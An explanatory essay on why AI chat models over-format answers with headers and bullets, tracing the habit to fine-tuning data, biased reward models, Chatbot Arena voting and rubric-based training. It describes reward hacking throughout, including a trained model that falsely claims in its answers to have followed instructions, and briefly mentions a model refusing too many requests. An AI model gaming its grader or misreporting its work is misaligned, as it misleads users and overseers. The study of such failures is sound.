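The result also differs from the twelve-model test, in which the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B used 1.91 pieces of markup per 1,000 words, about three and a half times its rate here. Freeburg ran this comparison on a local computer with a compressed copy of the model, which may explain some of the difference, but with so few essays it could also be chance. Both rates are lower than the base model's 3.4, so post-training may have reduced markup, though the size of the drop is very uncertain.

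A base model only continues text, so it might follow "Write a 1000-word essay" with an essay or with a web page that lists other assignments. The total of 28 doesn't show which of these the base model was formatting.

This base model's use of markup is also surprising because Meta had removed Markdown symbols from Llama 3's web text. Freeburg quotes Meta's explanation that they are "harmful to the performance of a model that is primarily trained on web data". Enough Markdown may have remained in other sources, such as code repositories, for the model to learn it anyway.

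Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, replaced the words in models' answers with "xxx", left only the Markdown, and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each one. It was right 73.1% of the time for five commercial chat models, where random guessing would give 20%. For four smaller models, where random guessing would give 25%, it was right 77.7% of the time for the post-trained versions but only 38.5% for the base versions. The researchers think the base models mostly wrote plain text.

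However, the two groups had different prompts. The post-trained models answered questions, while the base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text that its developers extracted mostly as plain text. If base models match the format of their prompts, plain prompts would produce plain continuations. So the result doesn't contradict Freeburg's 28 pieces of markup, but it can't show how much formatting post-training added.

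### Learning templates from other models

A model that can write Markdown still has to learn to use it in answers, and it can learn this during fine-tuning on example replies, before anyone has rated its answers. Qiu and colleagues examined two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a version from each stage of post-training. Many of the differences in formatting and stock phrases between the two families were already pronounced after fine-tuning. Later training widened the differences in headers, openings and closings but narrowed those in how densely the answers used lists.

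The study can't show exactly how much fine-tuning increased formatting, because the base models needed three worked examples to answer questions reliably, and the format of those examples could have affected the answers. The researchers tried one set of examples with markup and one without, and treated the results only as a reference point.

Developers often use another model to write the example replies because it is cheaper than hiring people. The new model can pick up the older one's style along with its information. Sun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT-generated conversations. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

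They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama and another copy on answers from Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Together, these experiments are good evidence that example replies can largely determine a model's style.

These results don't isolate formatting, because the classifier was given whole answers and could also use vocabulary. But templates are probably part of what the models copied. The same researchers found that ChatGPT often put headers above its answers and bolded the key point of each numbered item, while Claude used plainer lists. ChatGPT also tended to begin with words such as "certainly", and a classifier could identify a chat model about half the time from the first token of its answer. A new model trained on such replies may well use "Certainly!" and bold labels even for questions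 that the examples don't cover.

It is harder to tell how much copying has happened between commercial models. When the researchers left Grok out of the classifier's training and then ran the classifier on Grok's answers, it labeled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. This could mean that xAI, Grok's developer, trained Grok on text from ChatGPT, but xAI and OpenAI may have made similar choices independently. The classifier also had no "none of these" option, so it had to pick the closest match among the models it was trained on.

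A model can still learn to use headers by copying, even if the company training it doesn't reward them. If the example replies came from a model that already used headers often, fine-tuning could pass on the habit before the company had collected any preference ratings.

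## How did preference ratings come to reward formatting?

A new model can learn to use headers and bullets from example replies. The ratings that developers collect afterwards have often rewarded unneeded headers and bullets, although they could teach the model to leave them out.

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers about whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. One has a header and four bullets, and the other is a paragraph. The rater notices that difference immediately but would have to look up the law to find out which answer is right. If both sound plausible and there are fifty more pairs to judge, the rater may well pick the tidier one, and will record the choice but not the reason for it.

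When developers train a reward model on many such choices, it learns to give high scores to answers that resemble the winners. Accuracy may be something the winners share, but formatting is easier to learn, because a bullet looks the same in every answer and a false sentence about tenancy law looks much like a true one.

The assistant then trains on those scores, so even a slightly higher score for formatted answers makes formatting more likely. The model may lack the knowledge to answer the deposit question more accurately, but it can add bullets to an answer on any subject. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving what the developers wanted to measure.

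Some evidence supports the first step. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Raters who don't already know a fact won't notice an error in it, though they can still see that an answer is short.

### Judging the same words with and without formatting

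In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) followed the process from the ratings to the finished assistant, starting with 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. Emojis and links were about equally common in both.

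GPT-4 seemed to favour formatting more strongly. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 acts as the judge, 42.8% of winning answers had bold text, against 16.8% of losing ones. Lists appeared in 61.7% of winning answers and 50.0% of losing ones. In another dataset, where GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness separately, the gap for bold nearly vanished, but the gap for lists was still 6.6 percentage points.

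These counts can't show that formatting won the votes. The winning answers on Chatbot Arena were also 20% longer. On AlpacaEval, one answer in every pair came from GPT-4 itself, so any format GPT-4 used often would look popular if its answers usually won.

The researchers therefore ran a cleaner test on AI judges. They collected answers with a particular format, made a copy of each with the format removed, and asked the judge to compare the two. They used 200 pairs for each format. The table shows how often the formatted version won, with a tie counted as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo is a general model acting as a judge, and the others are open models that can score or compare answers.

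| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| Pairwise Llama 3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

Six of the seven judges strongly favoured bold text. Their preferences varied much more for the other formats, and FsfairX chose the version without emojis 85% of the time. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold but strengthened its preference for lists.

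The list figures for GPT-4 and Zephyr are uncertain because they don't match the paper's own breakdown of wins and ties, which implies 71% for GPT-4 and gives 82% for Zephyr. In that breakdown, GPT-4 called 53% of the list pairs a tie and chose the version without a list in only 2.5%, so when it had a preference, it nearly always chose the list.

Most of the reward models never produced a tie because they give each answer a precise score, so even a tiny difference decides the winner. ArmoRM's 98% for bold means that bold text almost always raised the score, but possibly by very little.

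Zhang and colleagues say that an unbiased judge should choose the formatted answer about 50% of the time. That standard is too strict if some of the answers were recipes or comparisons, where a good judge might favour the list. The 89.5% preference for bold text is harder to defend, since bolding a phrase improves few answers.

In two examples from the paper, formatting also reversed a judgement about content. One prompt asked who would speak the last word at the end of the world, and what that word would be. GPT-4 ranked a discussion of religion and literature above a set of imagined scenarios. After the researchers added bold text and numbering to the scenarios, GPT-4 ranked them first. The formatted version, as printed in the paper, omits the sentence that says who utters "Oops", although the prompt asked who would speak. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

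The researchers didn't show the 200 pairs to people. Their only evidence about human voters is the Chatbot Arena counts, which differences in length and quality could also have affected.

### How much biased data does it take?

In their next experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased a reward model. They removed every answer containing the format they were studying from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred to its plain copy.

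The reward model trained without those extra pairs showed almost no preference for lists, choosing them 51% of the time. That figure rose to 71.5% when the extra pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, the corresponding figures were 57.5%, 61% and 88%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.14% would be about 100 pairs if they calculated the percentage from that total.

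With 200 test pairs, chance alone can move a result by about seven points in either direction. The first rise for bold text could therefore be due to chance, but the rise for lists is too large.

The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn, because every extra pair favoured the format and the rest of the data had no formatted answers that lost. The researchers also made the extra pairs the same way as the test pairs. Real ratings are more mixed, since lists were common among the losing answers on Chatbot Arena too. The result is still worrying for developers, because a few hundred careless ratings could affect the reward model's scores for answers on every subject.

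### Best-of-n sampling and iterative DPO

A biased reward model affects users only when developers use it to choose answers or to train the model that writes them. The simplest method is best-of-*n* sampling, which requires no further training. The language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and the system shows the one that the reward model scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a reward model choose among up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B. With a reward model they had biased towards both bold and lists, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. More than a third of the chosen answers still had no list, so formatting alone can't have determined the choices. Both shares also rose with the reward model that wasn't trained on the extra pairs.

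Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the model. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Training then made the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, relative to the model's starting point. In the offline version, the researchers did this once with all 60,000 prompts. In iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three batches and used the model trained on each batch to write the answers for the next.

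They also tried PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. All three methods started from the same lightly formatted model and used the reward model that had both biases.

| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
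| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

Iterative DPO had a much larger effect on bold text than offline DPO, although both used the same number of prompts. Part of the reason is that the reward model can pick a bold answer only if at least one of the five answers to a prompt contains bold text. At the starting rate, only about 2% of prompts would have such an answer, assuming that every prompt was equally likely to produce one. After the first batch, the model was about as biased as the one from offline DPO. At that rate, roughly 19% of prompts in the second batch would have a bold answer, so each round gives the reward model more bold answers to choose from in the next.

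The other columns support the idea that formatting is easier to change than quality. Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times as common, while the programming score barely moved and the maths score rose by less than four points. The AlpacaEval win rate tripled, but its judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour formatting. The quality of answers to ordinary questions may also have improved, which tests of maths and programming wouldn't detect.

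Ordinary preference data was evidently enough to produce a large increase in formatting, even without the biased pairs the researchers injected. The paper also reports two earlier models with the same starting point, whose reward models hadn't seen those pairs. One, from a previous project by some of the same researchers, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, from a separate team, used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

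The 2024 preprint of *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues) counted formats in answers from models that ranked highly on AlpacaEval. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B used bold text in 86.9% of its answers, and a version with further preference training used it in 96.4%.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above many larger models on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes two differences. GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests.

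The research group that ran the site wanted to estimate how much style had contributed. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method called style control, which adds one term to the formula behind the ranking:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and *z* contains the differences between their answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. The coefficients in γ measure how much each difference affects votes, and γ·z is the total effect. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability, so zero becomes 50%. A computer finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes, then ranks the models by β alone.

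For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then put the results on a common scale. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Suppose model A is slightly weaker than model B, with β_A − β_B = −0.1. If their answers had the same style, A would win 47.5% of the time. Now suppose A's answers are longer and more heavily formatted, so that γ·z = 0.3. The total becomes 0.2, and A's chance of winning rises to 55%. An ordinary ranking would put A above B, but a ranking that controls for style would put B first.

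The change made a large difference to some models. The table shows their overall ranks, which can include ties.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini fell five places, and from 4th to 11th on difficult prompts. But the top model stayed first under every method, so style can't explain the whole ranking.

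Arena, as the site is now called, still uses this approach, though not everywhere. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. In 2026, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a new Gemini model was missing from the published style-controlled data for text, and a maintainer added it. In August 2025, however, Arena returned to the ordinary formula for answers that use web search because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

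In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections of the same kind for votes collected during ordinary chats. One was for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other was for the advantage models had when the earlier replies in the conversation came from the same company.

### Is it the markup or the length?

Formatted answers are often longer, so people who voted for them could have been choosing the extra detail. LMSYS fitted its formula three times to find out how much length and formatting each contributed to the votes. A larger coefficient means a stronger link with winning.

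| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markup | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markup only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The three markup coefficients add up to 0.211 when the formula leaves out answer length and 0.074 when it includes it. Controlling for length therefore removes about two thirds of the apparent effect of markup. Adding markup to the formula hardly changes the length coefficient.

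With these numbers, if A's answer were one unit ahead of B's on all four features, γ·z would be 0.323, close to the 0.3 in the invented example. If the answers were equally long and A's were ahead only on markup, γ·z would be 0.074, and A, the weaker model, would have a 49.4% chance of winning.

A coefficient describes the average effect of a feature across all votes, while a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its style is. A model that used very little markup could gain a lot from a small correction. This could explain why the ranking table seems to contradict the coefficients, with Claude 3 Opus rising eight places when LMSYS controlled for markup and only two when it controlled for length.

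Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar mixture. Its leaderboard is based on people's ordinary conversations in an app that occasionally interrupted to show them two answers side by side. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th, but controlling for Markdown left it in 1st.

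By contrast, OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without Markdown, rose from 9th to 5th when Scale AI controlled for Markdown and fell to 10th when Scale AI controlled for length.

Longer answers may also win because they are better, as LMSYS acknowledges. A worked explanation of a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and may well be more useful, so the length coefficient probably includes some real benefit. Markup can also make an answer longer, since a writer who adds four bold labels will probably write a sentence after each. If so, the length coefficient also includes some of the effect of formatting on votes.

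The paired test by Zhang and colleagues avoids most of this confusion because its two versions used nearly the same words. It shows that markup alone can sway AI judges. For human voters, length seems to matter much more than markup, but the evidence is observational.

### Can a reward model prefer a wrong answer because it looks better?

*RM-Bench* (2024), by Yantao Liu and colleagues, tested what happens when style and accuracy conflict. Each prompt had a correct answer and an incorrect one that differed in a small detail. The researchers prepared three versions of each answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown.

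A reward model then chose between the correct and incorrect answers in every combination of styles. In the hard cases, the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. Leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy in those cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Some hard cases paired a concise correct answer with a detailed incorrect one, so this figure combines the effects of length and markup. Only the comparison between the two detailed versions isolates the effect of Markdown.

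That result is now mainly of historical interest. In July 2025 the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper introduced a newer family of reward models and reported an overall score above 90% for the best one. Since the overall score is the average of the easy, normal and hard cases, that model must have scored above 70% on the hard ones. A reward model can evidently learn to give accuracy more weight than appearance, at least on this test.

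Newer reward models may still favor formatting. A model can pass *RM-Bench* by scoring a correct plain answer above an incorrect formatted one, and still score a correct answer higher for needless bullets. Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) reported that reward models' preferences for features such as length and list structure often differed from people's. Few tests from 2026 seem to isolate the effect of Markdown. Commercial developers rarely publish their reward models, so outsiders can't check the ones used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

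### Are voters entitled to the formatting they like?

Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, so it seems presumptuous to tell them they should have preferred something else. LMSYS itself says that style naturally matters to people. When a prompt in the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked for five countries that start with S, GPT-4 chose a numbered list over a line of names separated by commas, and many people would too. The ranking without style control is probably the better guide to which model the public will enjoy using.

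The votes include many questions for which a list was the right choice, so not every preference for formatting was a mistake.

However, a feature can correlate with winning even if nobody wants it. Scale AI found that people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Its researchers doubt that anyone enjoys waiting. They suggest that users may associate a delay with careful thought, or that the analysis missed some other cause. Similarly, voters may take headers and bullets as a sign that an answer is thorough.

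People can also like an answer at a glance without benefiting from it. Someone comparing the two replies to the concert question might sincerely vote for the bulleted one on first impression, and discover only when they tried to use it that it didn't say whether they would arrive on time.

Even a well-considered vote applies only to the question the voter asked. Choosing a bulleted packing list doesn't show how the assistant should explain a wilting plant to someone else, but a reward model can still apply the preference there. When GPT-4 is the judge, its vote is only a prediction of what a reader would like, so it doesn't deserve the respect due to a person's own taste.

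The experiment suggested earlier for the basil answers could separate these possibilities if researchers also asked for an immediate rating. If the formatted version got better ratings and led to better decisions, developers would have good reason to reward it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown.

Arena has since started to measure some of what people do after they receive an answer. Its leaderboard for AI agents, which launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download a file, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. These signals are closer to evidence of benefit than votes are, but they suit tasks that produce a file better than questions that need an explanation, because a user who misunderstands a bulleted answer may close the window without giving any signal.

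## How do rubrics, checklists and fixed templates make the habit rigid?

A preference rating records which answer was preferred, and the reward model has to infer why. With a rubric, developers write the reasons down before training begins, as a list of criteria for each prompt, and another language model usually does the grading. That should make it easier to reward accuracy and harder for an answer to score well by looking tidy. But if formatting is among the criteria, training will reward it on every prompt that includes that criterion, whether or not the reader needed it.

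### From criteria to a score

In the simplest version, the grader answers yes or no to each criterion. If criterion *k* has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Some graders can also give partial credit. A rubric may include faults, such as an invented fact, that lower the score when the grader finds them.

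Experts can write the criteria, but that is slow for a large training set, so developers often have a model do it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each instruction, the researchers collected answers from four small models of different sizes, then asked a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail and weight each item from 0 to 100. To grade an answer, the larger model scored each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, they averaged its result with the model's score.

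Sample answers help a model writing a rubric identify ways an answer can fail, but they can also influence which criteria it chooses. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) argues that criteria drawn from particular answers may be biased towards those answers and overlook requirements that all of them met or missed. If the better samples happened to have headings and the worse ones didn't, the model could make headings a requirement even though the question didn't call for them.

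### How formatting gets into the score

A rubric may include an explicit formatting criterion, such as "uses headings". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 12,956 criteria from a collection of medical and science rubrics. Criteria about style and communication had 11.3% of the weight. Headings and lists must have had less, because the category also covers wording, and the paper's example is a criterion for clear language without jargon.

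Vaguer criteria can also reward formatting. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A model could satisfy that criterion every time by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contained. The researchers give this as an illustration of the danger and don't report how often it happened.

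Even a rubric that never mentions layout may favour lists if graders find a point more easily in a list than in prose. Suppose a criterion for the wilting basil question is "tells the user to let the soil dry before watering again". The prose answer says this in its last sentence, so the grader has to read to the end to find it. The bulleted answer has an item labelled "Soil" that only tells the user to check the soil regularly, but a careless grader might give it the point anyway.

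Graders do make mistakes of this kind. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the grader used for training marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 21.1% of them, the grader had accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic, and in 32.9% it had given full credit when part of the requirement was missing. They didn't compare lists with prose. No published test seems to have given a rubric grader the same points in both forms, so the advantage of lists here is an inference.

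### How a minor criterion can decide the outcome

Suppose the rubric for the basil question gives 5 points for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 2 for headings or bullets. A complete answer names the cause, explains how wet soil harms the roots, and tells the user when to water again. The model writes a complete answer in prose and a bulleted one that leaves out when to water again.

| Answer | Accuracy (5) | Completeness (3) | Headings or bullets (2) | Total |
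|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prose | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Incomplete list | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The list gets the higher score without telling the user what to do. Both answers are accurate, so they score the same on accuracy, and the list gains more points for its bullets than it loses for the missing advice. This happens even though the weights look reasonable, with accuracy counting for half of the total and formatting for only a fifth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums, in which an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones.

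The next step in training can make the difference matter more. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the training program compares their scores. It subtracts the group's mean μ from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

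Suppose the model writes four answers about the basil. Two are complete prose and score 0.8, and two are incomplete lists and score 0.9. Subtracting the mean of 0.85 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives each prose answer −1 and each list +1. Training then discourages the correct, complete prose answers as strongly as if they were nonsense that scored 0.1, because two scores of 0.1 and two of 0.9 would also become −1 and +1.

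Formatting has this much influence only when the answers differ in little else. If one of the lists were inaccurate, it would lose 5 points and score 0.4. The prose answers would then get about +0.4 each, the accurate list +0.9 and the inaccurate one −1.7. Training would mostly discourage the false answer, but it would encourage the accurate list more than the prose. A small formatting criterion therefore probably matters most for questions the model already answers well, which include many everyday questions for a capable assistant. If all four answers had bullets, the criterion would not affect the comparison, so it would not push the model back towards prose.

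The result also depends on whether scores are normalised before or after they are combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a method that normalises the scores for each criterion first. In the basil example, the prose would then lead on completeness by exactly as much as the lists led on formatting. If the weights of 3 and 2 were applied after that, the prose would have the higher total score.

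### What models did when trained on rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions with a fairly accurate grader. They compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a seven-point scale, judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness.

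The researchers think this may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of a fault. It is much harder to list every way of padding an answer than to list the facts it should contain. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

The evidence is even weaker for formatting. The share of style criteria the model met rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%, while the share of safety disclaimer criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Most of the extra reward seems to have come from added facts and warnings. This is good evidence that rubrics can reward padding, but it doesn't show that they produced more headings or bullets.

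Yang and colleagues saw the formatting change when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics. They regularly tested the model on questions from other collections, scoring its answers with both the training grader and a stronger one. On the medical questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

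Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran to the length limit. These are extreme cases of a response template, and the researchers described these cases but did not count them. They also kept training long after quality had peaked, which a developer with a good independent test would try to avoid.

In another run, the researchers ignored about half of the criteria, chosen at random, at each step. The average late score from the stronger grader on the science questions rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. This would be expected if the original model had been exploiting criteria that applied in every round, although the researchers say their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

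Liu and Wang counted unnecessary endings in answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rubric-based rewards and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. After training with one of these rewards, Rubric-ARM, the model ended 133 answers with a summary or assessment of the answer, compared with 10 before training. In 56 cases the ending claimed that the answer had followed the instructions, compared with 1 before training.

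The model had in fact become worse at following instructions under strict checking, where the share of prompts on which it obeyed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Under looser checking, which tidies each answer slightly first, the share rose from 74.5% to 75.4%. Some of the strict failures may therefore have come from the added text. For example, if the model writes exactly fifty words and then adds a sentence confirming the count, the answer is longer than fifty words.

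On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the same model gained 9.1 points. The gain fell to 2.5 points with style controlled, so most of the apparent improvement came from how the answers looked or how long they were. The other rubric rewards didn't have this effect, and after training with them, at most 23 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment.

None of these experiments tests a formatting criterion on its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they deliberately added one. They gave Qwen3-4B a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a fixed three-part structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

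On a dataset of general instructions, the model began to exploit the bonus after about 300 steps. It later scored 27.3% on IFBench, a benchmark of checkable instructions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained the same way without the bonus. On a dataset of health questions, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. So rewarding a template can make a model use it and get worse at following instructions, but doesn't always. The experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary rubrics have this effect, because the bonus was large and deliberate.

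The researchers also tried bonuses for other features, including particular words and self-praise. In the six runs where the model exploited the bonus, it generally did so sooner if the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, though six runs are too few to be confident in this pattern. If it also holds for headings, their usefulness in manuals and long reports would make it easier for a model to learn to use them everywhere.

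*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), however, reports no systematic decline in quality after training with rubrics written by experts. The researchers read a sample of answers from before and after training, looking for ones that met criteria only in words or exploited a judge's preference for long answers. This check could have missed a modest increase in formatting, but the result suggests that carefully written criteria can avoid the worst of these problems.

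### Rewarding "exactly three bullet points"

Graders can most reliably apply criteria that a program can check. A few lines of code can count bullets, words or paragraphs and give the same verdict every time, which language models often can't do. Liu and Wang describe a prompt that asked for an answer containing the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13, and a grader that only read them chose the one with 13 in every trial.

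Developers have good reason to train models on checkable instructions like those in IFEval and IFBench. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points, a program can count them and give a reward of 1 or 0. Nobody can write such a program to check whether prose suits a question, because that depends on what the reader is trying to do. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* notes that rewards limited to checkable instructions can teach a model only to give exactly correct answers or to follow the required syntax or format.

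A program can just as easily check that an answer has no bullets. Training on checkable instructions can therefore help people who ask for prose. It may be one reason nearly all the models in Freeburg's essay test dropped their markup on request. This training doesn't teach a model what to do when the user says nothing about format, which is when over-formatting happens.

Practice with checkable instructions might still affect answers where nobody asked for formatting. If the training prompts ask for bullets, sections and highlighted phrases more often than for plain paragraphs, the model gets more practice at formatting and earns rewards for it. No published work seems to have measured this effect. A useful test would be to train two copies of a model, one mostly on requests for lists and the other mostly on requests for prose, and then ask both the same casual questions.

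### A reward model that prefers one format

Reward models trained on preferences can also impose a template without any written criterion. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, ACL 2025) reports this happening in preference training for commercial products. The models tended to produce one kind of writing, regardless of whether the user had requested, say, a technical article, an advertisement or a poem.

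Their explanation starts with the training formula for reward models, which uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the reward model added 10 points to every answer to one prompt, the differences would stay the same, so training would not correct the extra points. These points would be harmless if they depended only on the prompt.

But the reward model reads the prompt and the answer together. If every example answer to a request for a technical article looks like a technical article, the reward model may attach the extra points to that style. If the assistant later uses that style to answer a request for an advertisement, the answer would get the extra points too, and training would make such replies more common.

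One example prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave a technical article about a "Smart Health Plate" −3.01, slightly higher than the −3.15 it gave an actual advertisement.

The proposed correction, prompt bias calibration, adds a small component that predicts the average score of the answers to a prompt from the prompt alone. During training, an extra term keeps the scores close to this prediction. Developers then subtract the prediction from each score and use the result to train the assistant. With the correction, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

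The subtraction can't explain why the order changed, because both answers had the same prompt and lost the same amount. If the correction was responsible, it must have worked through the extra term in training. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO has the same limitation, because it removes points that every answer in the group received but leaves a bonus for one format in place.

The results were mixed. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with the corrected reward model, its score on DROP, a reading test, was 31.6, up from 29.5 with ordinary training, but its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy at judging ordinary chat answers also fell, from 89.7% to 74.0%. A version that also corrected for length did better, with 3.67 on MT-Bench and 88.2% on chat answers at the researchers' standard settings.

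None of these benchmarks measures how often the assistant used the wrong format, which was the original complaint. The paper offers a plausible cause and a few examples of reward models ranking answers more sensibly. Headings could plausibly gain extra points in the same way if they appear in nearly every example answer to some types of prompt, but the researchers didn't test that.

### The case for rubrics

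The best argument for rubrics is that people can read them. Anyone looking at the basil rubric can see the 2 points for headings or bullets and ask why they are there. Without that criterion, the prose scores 8 out of 8 and the list 7 out of 8, and in the group of four the prose gets +1 and the lists −1. A reward model has no such line to delete, so a developer who suspects that it favours bullets has to run something like the paired tests by Zhang and colleagues, then retrain the model or correct its scores.

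Developers have made repairs of this kind. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that, early in the project, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer and left out the answer itself. The researchers then gave every checklist one more requirement, with the maximum weight of 100. The response had to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suit the context. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a system that looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training starts.

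Checklists can also help a model follow a user's own instructions about format. If a user asks for a letter without bullet points, a checklist can include that requirement. In the same 2025 study, the model strictly followed every instruction in 72.5% of IFEval prompts before training. Training with a leading reward model reduced that share to 68.0%, while training with checklists left it at 72.6% and gave a better result on a test of more open-ended instructions.

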